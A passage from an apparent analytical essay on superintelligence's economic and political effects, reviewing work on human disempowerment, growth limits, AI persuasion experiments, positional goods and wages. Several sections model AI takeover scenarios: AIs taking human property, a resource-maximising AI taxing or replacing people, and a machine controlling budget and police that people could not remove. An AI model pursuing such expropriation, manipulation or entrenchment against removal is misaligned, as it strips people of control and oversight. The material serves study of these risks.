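Norway escaped by a different route, having been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research finding that countries that were already fairly democratic mostly avoided the harm. This is the most hopeful evidence in the three comparisons, because it suggests that good institutions can survive a fall in the state's need for its citizens. But Norway is only a partial test, because it still gets about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil and still needs Norwegians to drill, teach and serve in the army.

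Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, thinks the closest precedent for a catastrophic outcome is what colonialism did to indigenous societies. Their skills and customs had suited the world they lived in, and lost much of their value when outsiders imposed a different one. A milder case is the samurai, who trained all their lives with the sword but could not defeat conscripted peasants with modern rifles. Carvalho fears that people competing with AI would similarly stop investing in their own abilities, and that human productivity would therefore collapse just as the machines improved. He presents this as an unlikely extreme.

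The parallel illustrates the loss of purpose and how little a weaker group's claims may count, but it is less useful for explaining causes. Colonists brought diseases that killed a large part of many populations, and they had aims that the inhabitants had no chance to influence. People are building AI systems themselves and can still try to decide what aims those systems will have. Kulveit and colleagues draw a gentler lesson from the same history. Many Indigenous cultures in North America now produce more art and reach wider audiences than before, but remain marginal in the countries around them. Human culture as a whole might likewise flourish without much effect on events.

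### Whether people could keep what they own

The main reply is that people could keep control without jobs by owning the AI firms and living on the profits. Even a shrinking share might be worth a great deal. Suppose people own everything at first, and each time the economy doubles, their share falls by a tenth because some of the new wealth ends up under the control of AI systems. After seven doublings, they would own a little less than half of an economy 128 times as large, making them about 61 times as rich as at the start. After 44 doublings, they would own less than 1%. They would still be far richer than at the start, but others would outbid them for anything in fixed supply, including political influence.

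Hanson argued in 2009 that people should therefore worry less about what AIs value than about whether everyone accepts the same law. Voters could also change the law to protect themselves. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes special corporations for AI agents. It cites taxes, redistribution, and people's power to vote and regulate in response to the objection that these corporations would speed up human disempowerment.

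However, property rights last only while someone is able and willing to enforce them. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land. Six years later, American soldiers forced the Cherokee out, and thousands died. A legal system can strip one group of its rights and remain reliable for everyone else. American settlers went on trusting their own deeds after the Cherokee lost theirs. AIs might therefore take human property even if they wanted to preserve the law that protected their own.

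Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, asks when a much stronger AI would choose not to take everything. He assumes the AI gives human welfare no weight, wants as many resources as possible, and wants something people produce, such as zinc. If punishing theft would hurt people less than the theft itself, the AI buys the zinc. If the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can move their production elsewhere, so it takes only as much as they will tolerate. Even if it has no rivals, a patient AI taxes people, as a dictator who expected a long reign might, because people who lose everything have no reason to produce more.

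Let *S* be what the AI gains in the first year by taking everything, *s* what it can take in each later year from people who have given up, and *T* the tax it could collect every year instead. Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the value it now places on one unit of zinc a year from now. Taxing forever is at least as good for the AI as taking everything if

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

With *S* = 100, *s* = 10 and *T* = 40, the AI will tax people if *δ* is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it would not age. In his last case, the AI has only one chance to steal. People then produce just enough for themselves, which leaves nothing worth stealing, and the AI pays in advance if it is patient enough to wait for the goods. He concludes that complete plunder can happen only if punishment, escape and patience all fail.

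The result depends heavily on the AI wanting what people make. Thompson argues that even a more capable AI would leave zinc to people because it had better uses for its time. But people also occupy land and use energy. If machines in the same place could produce more than the tax was worth, a patient AI would have a reason to replace the people, just as farmers sold horses they had looked after for years once they could afford tractors. Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people, and suggests that people might pay it to limit the harm it did them, though it is hard to see what they could offer.

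Humans are also far from keeping control in his better outcomes. The taxed people in his model have no choices left to make and keep only what the AI finds it profitable to leave them. They avoid a catastrophe, but the human part of history has still ended.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) models what happens as an AI's need for people falls. People and the AI bargain over a fixed stock of resources. Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, so that people could live as well as before on a tenth of the stock, and suppose a tenth is also enough to keep their labour and institutions going. The AI can give them that tenth and use the rest with their help, or keep everything and work without them. If it would be less than 90% as productive without them, some deal leaves both sides better off. If it would be more than 90% as productive,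 an AI that cares nothing for people does better alone.

People might still deter the AI by threatening damage. If it did not need them at all, the damage would have to exceed a tenth of what it could produce, so a fixed amount of damage would no longer deter it once its output grew large enough. Mohseni assumes, without claiming to prove, that AI will become independent of people and harder for them to hurt. If both assumptions are right, only an AI that cares about people will leave them as well off as they were before it existed. The economist Matthew Barnett argues, in reply to this sort of reasoning, that an AI that does not need people also has less reason to harm them. That seems right if the AI can easily get resources elsewhere, but not if it wants the land people live on.

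The later history of treaty rights in America supports the view that what the stronger party cares about decides the outcome. In 1974 a federal judge ruled that treaties from the 1850s entitled tribes in Washington State to up to half of the fish. The tribes still could not have defeated the United States, but they had kept pressing their claim, and enough people in the stronger society had come to believe that it should keep its promises.

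AI systems loyal to people are therefore the most promising form of the reply. Everyone might have an AI delegate that understood the new economy and argued for its owner's interests, as Kulveit and colleagues also recommend. Competition could undermine this loyalty, since an AI that spends resources on people has less left for growth. Mohseni finds that when systems that keep more for themselves spread faster, loyal ones survive only if somebody reliably penalises the others. The disadvantage might be small, though, because a loyal AI could reinvest nearly everything on its owner's behalf. Feeding and housing a person would cost almost nothing compared with the fortune it managed. So human property could survive superintelligence, but only if the systems that enforced it were loyal to people.

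### What would end and what would go on

If loyal machines did nearly all the governing, the human part of history might not be over. An airline passenger chooses where to go without flying the plane. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes delegation, which people can reverse, from permanent disempowerment, in which they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. By that standard, people could leave everything to machines and keep their part in history as long as they could still replace those machines. Without a realistic way to regain influence, they could lose that part even if they were rich and contented.

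The comparisons with oil states and colonies mostly describe a conflict between humans, in which a small elite no longer needs everyone else. Carvalho says this conflict is the pressing problem. That world would be terrible, but a few people would still direct it. The human part of history would end only if the same competition later forced the elite to hand over its own decisions to AI, as boards might have to replace chief executives with AI systems that did the job better.

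Gradual disempowerment is also hard to reconcile with a standstill, because the rivalry that pushes firms and states to give up human control would keep changing which of them are most powerful. A singleton that ended the rivalry would also end the pressure to remove people, although it might exclude them for its own reasons. Drago and Laine predict a static society, in which whoever owns capital when AI replaces labour remains dominant. This fits poorly with their account of companies and states competing to survive, and with what happened to the English landowners.

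Kulveit and colleagues expect only people's loss of influence to be permanent. Their argument explains the loss much better than it explains why people could never regain influence. People without leverage could not compel anyone to restore it. But if the powers that replaced them kept competing and changing, one of them might some day have a reason to give people a say.

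## The case that superintelligence would stay within ordinary history

Some writers doubt that superintelligence would have the enormous effect on the economy or the state that all the arguments so far imply. They think something other than a shortage of intelligence holds back political and economic change. A very capable machine would still have to wait for materials, experiments, construction and people's consent, as inventors always have. On this view, people would stay in charge, growth would stay fairly close to its usual range, and voters would still argue about everyday issues such as water bills.

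### Three limits on a clever machine

In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, an October 2025 column, Fukuyama responds to predictions that superintelligent AI will make advanced economies grow by 10, 15 or 20% a year, when 2 to 3% now counts as substantial. He sets aside whether such machines are possible, but if they are, he expects large productivity gains, not explosive growth. Humanity already has more brainpower than ever before, and he thinks growth depends on what people can build in the physical world.

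He first argues that the planet cannot give eight billion people an American standard of living, and that at 10% growth China, America and Europe would soon run out of farmland, water and energy. An economy growing at that rate would be almost eleven times as large after 25 years. But output can grow without a matching rise in material use. American output has grown by more than half since 2000, while the country's energy use has hardly changed, partly because it imports more of its goods. Material limits must matter eventually, but they are a weak reason to rule out a few decades of fast growth.

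Fukuyama's next limit is the need for trial and error. Designers try an idea, watch it fail and change it, and he holds that no amount of intelligence could simulate real objects well enough to replace this process. He thinks software has misled people, because a program can reach a billion users without anyone manufacturing a new device.

AlphaFold, an AI program that Fukuyama himself praises, is a partial counterexample. Working out the shape of one protein in a laboratory could take months or years, whereas AlphaFold can predict it in minutes. But its designers trained it on more than a hundred thousand shapes that laboratories had measured over several decades. A superintelligence would probably need far fewer experiments than people do, but it would still need some.

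The last limit is political. Fukuyama heard an engineer from a leading AI firm suggest that AGI would soon bring clean drinking water to struggling cities in poor countries. He replies that everyone already knows what a good city water system looks like. Residents do not want to pay more, unionised water workers do not want to lose their jobs to automation, and business owners do not want their streets torn up. The finance minister has other priorities and cannot raise taxes. In many poor countries, armed gangs also buy water where it is cheap and resell it at extortionate prices. Fukuyama writes that a superintelligence might understand these obstacles but would have "no way of overcoming" them.

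This political limit is the strongest of the three, because a council can block a project forever, while materials and experiments usually only delay it. But it is in some tension with Fukuyama's claim to Walker that technology drives history. Many people opposed factories and railways, which changed governments anyway. The two claims are compatible if politics mostly slows technology down, but then the column gives a reason to expect slow change, not unchanged political systems.

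### From invention to everyday use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They object to treating AI as a separate species, which they think both hopeful and fearful forecasts tend to do. They do not mean that AI is minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson contrasts them with people who see AI as the end of work, of history or of human life.

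Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology* divide the spread of a technology into stages. Researchers first invent a method, such as large language models. Companies turn it into products, such as an AI code editor. Individuals then start using the products, perhaps to make simple apps. Later, people change how they do things to take full advantage of the products. A model's score on a test belongs to the first stage and does not measure whether products built on the model are useful.

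Electricity shows why the last stage can take so long. In the 1890s, many American factory owners replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor that turned the same shafts and belts, and they gained little. The big gains came mostly in the 1920s, after owners had given each machine its own motor and laid out new factories to suit the work.

Narayanan expects AI to follow a similar course. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he told the political scientist Mounk that AI's effects would arrive over "decades, not months or years". Mounk replied that anything on the scale of electricity still sounds fairly abnormal. Mounk seems right. If AI resembles electricity, people will have time to respond to it, but their grandchildren may live under institutions nobody today would recognise.

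Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their position as AI has improved. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warned that readers who had adopted their view because GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood the view. The essays listed in their index *At a glance* argue that no capability threshold will bring sudden effects, and one from June 2026 argues that AI has not replaced software engineers and won't.

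TechTarget's *What seeing AI as normal technology means for IT leaders* quotes the central claim of the "normal technology" view, that benefits and risks "are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". This is less reassuring when the developer is also the user, because an AI company can use a new model for its own research as soon as it is ready, without having to persuade customers to adopt it. People also needed time to learn how to use past technologies, whereas a sufficiently capable AI could do much of that learning itself.

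### Why the slowest task sets the pace

Suppose a city needs ten years to build a reservoir: five for surveys, design and planning, and five for permits and construction. If a machine could do all the thinking instantly, the reservoir would still take five years, so the project would go twice as fast. A machine that thought ten times as fast as people would cut the total to five and a half years, which is most of the possible time savings.

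More generally, if thinking takes up a share *p* of a project's time and becomes *k* times as fast, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

times as fast. However large *k* gets, this never exceeds 1/(1 − *p*). Computer scientists call the result Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster.

The city could still start several reservoirs at once, since it would no longer be short of planners, though it would need more builders. A superintelligence might also shorten the other half of the work, permits and construction. If better construction methods and simpler applications halved that part, the reservoir would take two and a half years, a quarter of the original time. The twofold limit on the speedup applies only if permits and construction stay as slow as they are now.

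Economists apply similar reasoning to whole economies. They call tasks complements when having more of one makes the others more valuable but cannot replace them. A hospital with unlimited free diagnoses can still treat only as many patients as its nurses, the weak link, can look after. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If *σ* is below 1, every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves total output finite.

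The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if machines did some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed. If those tasks now account for a share *s* of GDP, total output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)).

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so with *σ* at 0.5, infinitely good software would make the country only 2% richer. Jones and Tonetti also consider all the work that someone could do remotely at a computer, which they put at a third of GDP. With their preferred value of 0.3 for *σ*, doing all of it infinitely well would raise output by less than a fifth.

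That result depends heavily on *σ*. Output would rise by 50% if *σ* were 0.5 and more than triple if it were 0.75. The calculation also leaves the displaced office workers idle. Output would rise further if they retrained as nurses and builders, which would strengthen the remaining weak links.

Jones and Tonetti then build a model in which machines gradually take over more tasks, including research. They estimate that machines in American business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. In the computer industry the difference is 9.5 points. They run the model forward with each figure.

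| | Machines improve as in American business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year in 2075 | 9.6% a year in 2040 |
| Income per person by 2060 | 13% above the old trend | Infinite, unless some essential tasks always need people |

Infinite income is impossible, so the last entry marks where the model breaks down. The entry does show that growth can be very fast despite weak links if machines eventually replace all of them. In the slower case, the average American in 2060 would hardly notice the difference AI had made to economic growth.

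The evidence behind these figures is thin. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call a "heroic measurement". If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of machines' advantage in American business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. They also label the paper preliminary.

Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) says the two groups disagree largely because economists treat weak links as a serious constraint. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of what Jones says but predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because it forecasts earlier automation.

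### When machines also supply the labour

Models of explosive growth usually assume that AI and robots can do all the work, or nearly all of it. Jones and Tonetti list several studies that consider this possibility, including Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023), Epoch AI (2025), and Davidson and three colleagues (2025). A country that doubles its machines today doesn't double its output, because it has no more workers to run them. If machines could also do the workers' jobs, doubling the machines would double the workforce too, and so could double output.

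Full automation alone would not make growth explode immediately. Jones and Tonetti start from an economy with $100 of capital, such as machines and buildings, for about every $40 of annual output. The economy reinvests a fifth of that output, or $8, while $5 of the capital wears out, so the capital stock grows by 3% a year. If machines did all the work but produced no more per dollar of capital, output would also grow by only 3% a year.

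Now suppose research doubles what $100 of machines can produce. The economy then reinvests $16, loses $5 and grows by 11%. After another doubling it grows by 27%. If machines do the research too, a larger economy can run more of them and improve them faster, so growth keeps accelerating until something runs short.

So both sides could accept the same equations and still disagree about the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades include calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten. If *σ* were 0.3 and 5% of tasks always needed people, infinitely productive machines on the other 95% would make the economy only about 3.6 times as large. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is half a percent a year.

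Better robots might well learn to rewire a building, but an official's signature on a permit is different because it matters who signs. A parliament could keep a weak link in place indefinitely by legally requiring a person to do a job that a machine could do better. Whether it would keep that requirement while other countries grew much faster is a political question that cannot be answered by estimating *σ*.

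AI 2040, a sequel to the AI 2027 scenario, describes extreme machine-driven growth. According to Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*, AI 2040's preferred plan has the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Even with that delay, real GDP grows by 50% in 2032 and by an average of 100% a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12%. An economy that doubled every year for five years would become 32 times as large.

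The newsletter calls this absurd and predicts an intense public backlash, noting that Rhode Island has just regulated self-checkouts to protect jobs. A backlash is likely, but that doesn't make the growth economically impossible. For the economy in the example above to grow 50% a year, $100 of machines would have to produce about seven times as much as now if the economy still reinvested a fifth of its output, or a little more than twice as much if it reinvested three-fifths. Hanson's growth modes also suggest large jumps in growth have happened before. The date is implausible, though, because factories would have to produce enough robots, and governments would have to let the robots take most jobs, within about six years.

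There may also be a weak link that gets worse as AI improves. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the limit on growth will be people's capacity to check AI systems' work. Having a machine do a task keeps getting cheaper, but checking the result still takes human time. They think this explains why people first adopted AI for chat, images and short pieces of code, which users can judge in seconds.

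But competition would tempt firms to skip the checks. Catalini and colleagues fear a "Hollow Economy" in which measured output soars but much of it doesn't do what anyone wanted. They also expect firms to stop hiring the junior staff who would later have become expert checkers. Human checking limits growth only if people insist on it, and measured growth might be highest just after they stop.

AI could be dangerous even if it doesn't cause explosive growth. Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers sooner. AI has to improve nearly every link to make an economy much richer, but someone could do enormous damage by using it to break one, such as the financial system. Fukuyama, who is also sceptical about explosive growth, discusses AI as an existential threat in *Francis Fukuyama on Agentic AI and the Problem of Delegation*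 and warns that people will hand too much authority to machines.

### Could a machine get the water pipes laid?

That warning applies to Fukuyama's own water story, which assumes that a superintelligence would give advice and then wait while the city ignored it. A superintelligence would have better prospects if it could also persuade, organise or govern people.

The best evidence on persuasion comes from four experiments at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026, since revised). In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner, and rated it again. They were not told whether the partner was a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with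 an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than the unrelated chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

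AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent about eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let debaters review their earlier conversations, practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true, and participants mostly couldn't spot the false ones.

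In a fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or a professional fundraiser and could then give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the unrelated chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, while the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's persuasive effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

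In Fukuyama's city, the residents who dislike higher bills are most like these participants. An AI might persuade many of them, though perhaps only until the bills arrived. But the participants lost nothing by changing a survey answer, whereas a worker at the water authority might lose a job. The effect of one conversation would also have to last through years of construction. Nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations would work better.

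The AI systems in these experiments fell well short of superintelligence, so the results do not show the most a machine could achieve. A more capable system might choose better arguments instead of more of them. But it could not make people read faster, which would limit its influence if persuasion depends on volume. The project's opponents could also use AI. Hackenburg and colleagues note that if everyone has the same systems, influence may pass to the companies that build them and decide what the systems argue for.

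A machine that could organise might do better than one that only argued. It could find a lender, schedule the digging so that shops lost little trade, guarantee the workers' jobs and offer everyone a deal that left them better off. Human officials try this too, and one reason they fail is that each group exaggerates its losses to get more compensation. This is Fearon's problem of private information again, which better calculation alone would not solve.

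New technology can also let people bypass an obstacle. In much of Africa, people waited years for a telephone line from a state monopoly, until mobile networks made the line unnecessary. Cheap equipment for purifying rainwater or waste water at home might let people bypass an obstructive water authority, and would take customers away from the gangs. Fukuyama's claim that a superintelligence could not overcome the politics is too strong if a superintelligence could make much of that politics unnecessary.

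The gangs might respond with violence, and then somebody would need force to stop them. If officials gave a machine control of the budget and the police, it might lay the pipes over any objection. Paris got new aqueducts and sewers in the 1850s and 1860s partly because Napoleon III backed his prefect, Georges-Eugène Haussmann, against many objectors. Haussmann lost his post in 1870, when the emperor needed the support of Haussmann's critics, but a machine that no longer needed anyone's support would be harder to remove.

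In that case the obstacle would be gone, but the city would no longer be an example of ordinary history, because its politics would have changed far more than its plumbing. Fukuyama's example works best against people who expect superintelligence to make everyone rich while leaving political power where it is.

### What would show the limits giving way

Growth figures should distinguish between Jones and Tonetti's two cases fairly soon. American growth should pass 6% a year by 2030 if machines improve everywhere as fast as they have in the computer industry, but it will still be close to 2% if automation continues at its historical pace. Slow growth would not prove that the limits are permanent, because in the slower case an economy that will eventually automate everything looks almost the same for 75 years as one that will always need people for 3% of tasks.

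Spending patterns would give another clue. When tasks are complements, a task that becomes much cheaper takes a smaller share of total spending, because people can't use much more of it without more of the others. So if AI makes thinking very cheap and thinking's share of spending falls, weak links are still limiting growth. If the share rises, cheap thinking is replacing other things, and Jones and Tonetti's small estimate of the gains would be too low. The share of income going to owners of capital rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023 in their data, and a continued climb towards 100% would suggest that machines were taking over the last tasks too.

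Governments could also record how long each stage of a project takes. If design time for power lines and reservoirs fell sharply while total time hardly changed, the other stages would still be limiting how fast projects get built. Shorter approval times would be harder to interpret, since officials might have better evidence or might have stopped checking.

Useful experiments on persuasion would involve many conversations over a year and decisions in which people have something to lose, such as a vote on a pay deal or a local tax. They would also test the AI against opponents who have their own AI.

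The most direct test of Fukuyama's example would be to follow water projects that have already failed for political reasons. If cities with access to much better AI still cannot finish them, he is right that a lack of intelligence was not the obstacle. If the cities succeed, researchers should ask whether the projects' opponents changed their minds, accepted compensation, lost their power to obstruct because of new technology, or were forced to give way.

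## Whether scarcity and rivalry for status would survive abundance

If those limits gave way and machines could make nearly everything people now buy, money might disappear, as Musk expects. If economics ended, much of politics might end too, since people argue so often about who gets what. But abundance would not end every kind of scarcity. It could end absolute need, such as hunger. It would also make land, energy, computing power and matter go further, though their supply would still be limited. It could not multiply positional goods, whose value depends on other people having less of them.

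### Enough for everyone, but still at a price

Absolute need is the easiest of these to end, because an adult needs roughly 2,500 calories a day however rich the world becomes. Farmers already produce more than that for every person alive, yet hundreds of millions still go hungry, mostly because they are too poor to buy food or because war keeps it from them. A much richer world would need much less generosity to feed everyone, because it could do so for a tiny share of its income.

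Scarcity is harder to end in medicine, because each new treatment creates a new need. Nobody in 1930 could complain of being denied a kidney transplant, because the operation didn't exist yet. If someone found a cure for ageing, going without it would be a terrible deprivation.

Economists call a good scarce when its price is above zero. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, argues that scarcity in this sense will always remain. Air is free because one person's breathing leaves plenty for everyone else. Computing power could become extremely cheap, but it would not become free, because someone could always use more of it to look for a drug or train a better AI, and using it for one purpose would still mean giving up another.

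Korinek also argues that AI cannot make everything cheap, because the prices that matter are relative, and relative prices cannot all fall together. If a house costs as much as ten robots today and a thousand robots later, robots have become cheaper relative to houses, which means houses have become more expensive relative to robots. He thinks computers, robots and human labour may become cheaper relative to housing, energy and food.

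People can often find ways around a limited resource. Expensive land led builders to invent skyscrapers, and Korinek suggests that it might eventually push machines to settle beyond Earth. Nuclear fusion could make energy much cheaper. Ultimately, matter and the energy it can turn into would be the only resource nobody could make more of.

Some scarcity is deliberate. Governments grant patents to reward inventors, and a patent can keep the price of a medicine high even when the medicine costs almost nothing to make. If machines did the inventing, a parliament might decide that the reward was no longer worth the high prices. People would have to settle that question through politics, however rich they were.

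### The best sites and the highest ranks

No amount of growth can satisfy everyone's desire for distinction, exclusive access or positions of leadership. Fred Hirsch made this argument in *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, part of his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*, which introduced the term "positional goods". Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, gives the examples of a holiday home in the Hamptons and a place at Harvard. Fred Hirsch's definition, quoted in Donald Hirsch's *Some reflections on the positional economy 25 years on*, also includes things that crowding spoils. A quiet beach is one example. Tim Jackson's *Social Limits to Growth* explains that Fred Hirsch thought rich societies would reach these social limits sooner than physical ones.

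Imagine an island with 100 households, each earning £50,000 a year, and ten plots beside its only lake. The ten households willing to pay the most rent the plots, at roughly the price the eleventh would pay, say a fifth of its income, or £10,000 a year. If machines raise every household's income to £500,000 while food, cars and clothes cost the same as before, the eleventh household will offer £100,000. The rent rises to match, and the same ten households live by the lake.

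If the eleventh household alone had become richer, it would have got a plot. Similarly, standing on tiptoe helps one person see a parade only if the rest of the crowd doesn't do it too, which is the image in the title of Shaharit's *If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better* (2016).

Growth has still done the islanders a lot of good. After paying rent, a lakeside household has £400,000 to spend on other things, up from £40,000. Gershuny (1978), in *Standing on each other's shoulders?*, took Hirsch to be claiming that growth only pushes up the price of scarce positional goods, and called this fallacious. The example supports Gershuny. But competition for plots could still take a growing share of income. Once households have all the cars and clothes they want, they might offer two-fifths of their income for a plot, and the rent would then rise twentyfold.

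Higher rent only moves money from tenants to landowners, but other contests use up real resources. If every parent hires a tutor to help a child win one of a hundred school places, a hundred children still get in, and the tutors' time has gone into changing which ones. CUSP's *Why do we still worship at the altar of economic growth?* notes that the economist Robert Frank describes such spending among rich consumers as an "arms race". Superintelligence could make these races worse, because rivals could use almost unlimited computing power on a lawsuit or an election campaign. Status rivalry could therefore make even plentiful computing power scarce again.

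People can reduce the rivalry by competing at different things or in separate groups. A thousand chess players have one champion if they play in one league, but a hundred if they play in a hundred separate clubs. This is one good reason to agree with Lee that Hirsch is needlessly gloomy, though separate clubs help less if everyone knows which one is the best. Some things also can't be divided this way. Abundance would do less to end politics than to end economics, because a country has one head of government and one law on abortion, and people who care about these will compete over them even if they have everything else they want.

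### Wages when machines can do all the work

Korinek explains the effect on wages by dividing economic history into three ages. He writes output *Y* as a technology level *A* times a function *F* of the inputs to production.

- Before industry, *Y* = *A F*(*T*, *L*), where *T* is land and *L* is labour. Land was scarce, and population grew until wages were just enough to live on.
- In the industrial age, *Y* = *A F*(*K*, *L*), where *K* is capital such as buildings and equipment. People could build more capital but could not quickly produce more workers, so labour became the scarce input. Output in advanced countries rose about twentyfold, and wages rose with it.
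- With AGI and capable robots, *Y* = *A F*(*K*, *L* + *M*), where *M* is the machines that can do human work.

The plus sign in the last formula means a machine can take a worker's place. Employers would then pay a person no more than a machine costs for the same work, and factories could keep making more machines. Labour would lose the special position it has held since the Industrial Revolution.

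Korinek and the economist Donghyun Suh simulated four versions of the transition. The versions differ in how quickly machines take over tasks and whether any tasks always remain for people.

| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | More tasks each year, but never all of them | They keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | They rise at first, then collapse before machines can do everything |
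| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | They start to collapse in year 3 |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks at once, but never all of them | They collapse, then recover and grow |

In the baseline AGI scenario, the economy eventually grows by 18% a year, so society would not be poor even if wages were low. Korinek points out that a small part of the extra output could compensate the workers, though they would need the political power to get it.

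Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about wages. He assumes that machines will eventually be able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that total computing power will grow without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not have to. Producing energy is probably bottleneck work. Hospitality and the arts may be supplementary, since people value them but the economy could keep growing without more of them.

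In Restrepo's model, machines eventually do all kinds of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, and there may be some supplementary work that only people do. Restrepo calls it only an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated, but Fortune (2026) reported this as a claim that most human work won't be automated.

Suppose replacing an hour of an accountant's work takes computing power that could otherwise produce £60 worth of goods. An employer will pay the accountant up to £60 an hour, because hiring her frees that computing power for other uses. If total computing power doubles, she still earns £60 an hour, although the economy is much larger. A hotel receptionist whose job nobody has automated earns less than the value of the computing power needed to replace him, because the hotel would replace him if he earned more.

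Labour's share of income therefore falls towards zero, but this could take decades. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹. At the higher figure for the brain, eight billion people have about eight million times the computing power of all today's computers. Computing power would have to double about 30 times before his formula guaranteed that labour's share was below 1%. That would take roughly 50 years at the average pace since 2007, or less if machines could do people's work with fewer operations than a brain uses.

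Restrepo finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. He admits that this argument fails if they need other scarce resources, since machines would compete for those too. In Korinek's formula, workers and machines both need capital, which helps explain how wages can collapse there. Land would cause the same problem. If an energy company will pay ten times what a wheat field earns, villagers who own their fields can lease them out and live better than before, but those who rent may lose them.

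If AI does scientific research, Restrepo's equations imply that wages rise with technology. If computing power grew by 10% each year and the research raised productivity by 5%, output would grow by about 15% and wages by 5%. Wages would keep rising, but labor's share of income would keep shrinking.

Restrepo doubts that customers would insist on being served by a human. His example is an AI therapist that is always available and as good as a team of the world's best. Korinek thinks people may go on wanting human therapists, athletes and priests for some time, but expects the demand to decline as machines improve.

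Rivalry for status, which Hirsch considered wasteful, might keep people employed and prevent labour's share of income from declining. Machines could not create more human hours, so a meal cooked by a person could become a positional good, like a plot beside a lake. If the owners of computers always spent a tenth of their income on human cooks, teachers and musicians, labour's share could not fall much below a tenth, and total wages would grow with the economy.

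### Whether anyone would still need prices

A world with scarce resources has to allocate them somehow, but it might not need markets. In the 1920s, the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that socialist planners could not use equipment and materials efficiently, because without private ownership these would have no market prices. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board with enough information could set the prices itself.

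Hayek (1945) objected in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no board could have enough information. Much of what matters is what he called knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipping agent knows which lorry is about to leave half empty. He thought prices let people benefit from such knowledge without collecting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less without needing to know why.

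AI could weaken this objection in two ways, according to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*. It can record knowledge that used to exist only in local people's heads, and it can process far more information than any human manager. They model a company whose headquarters or local managers could own its assets. Suppose there are *N* similar branches, and headquarters can handle information from *K* of them. Let *λ* be how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the branches, and let *α*, between 0 and 1, be the share of its uncoordinated value that the effort keeps without headquarters. Central ownership is better if

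*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

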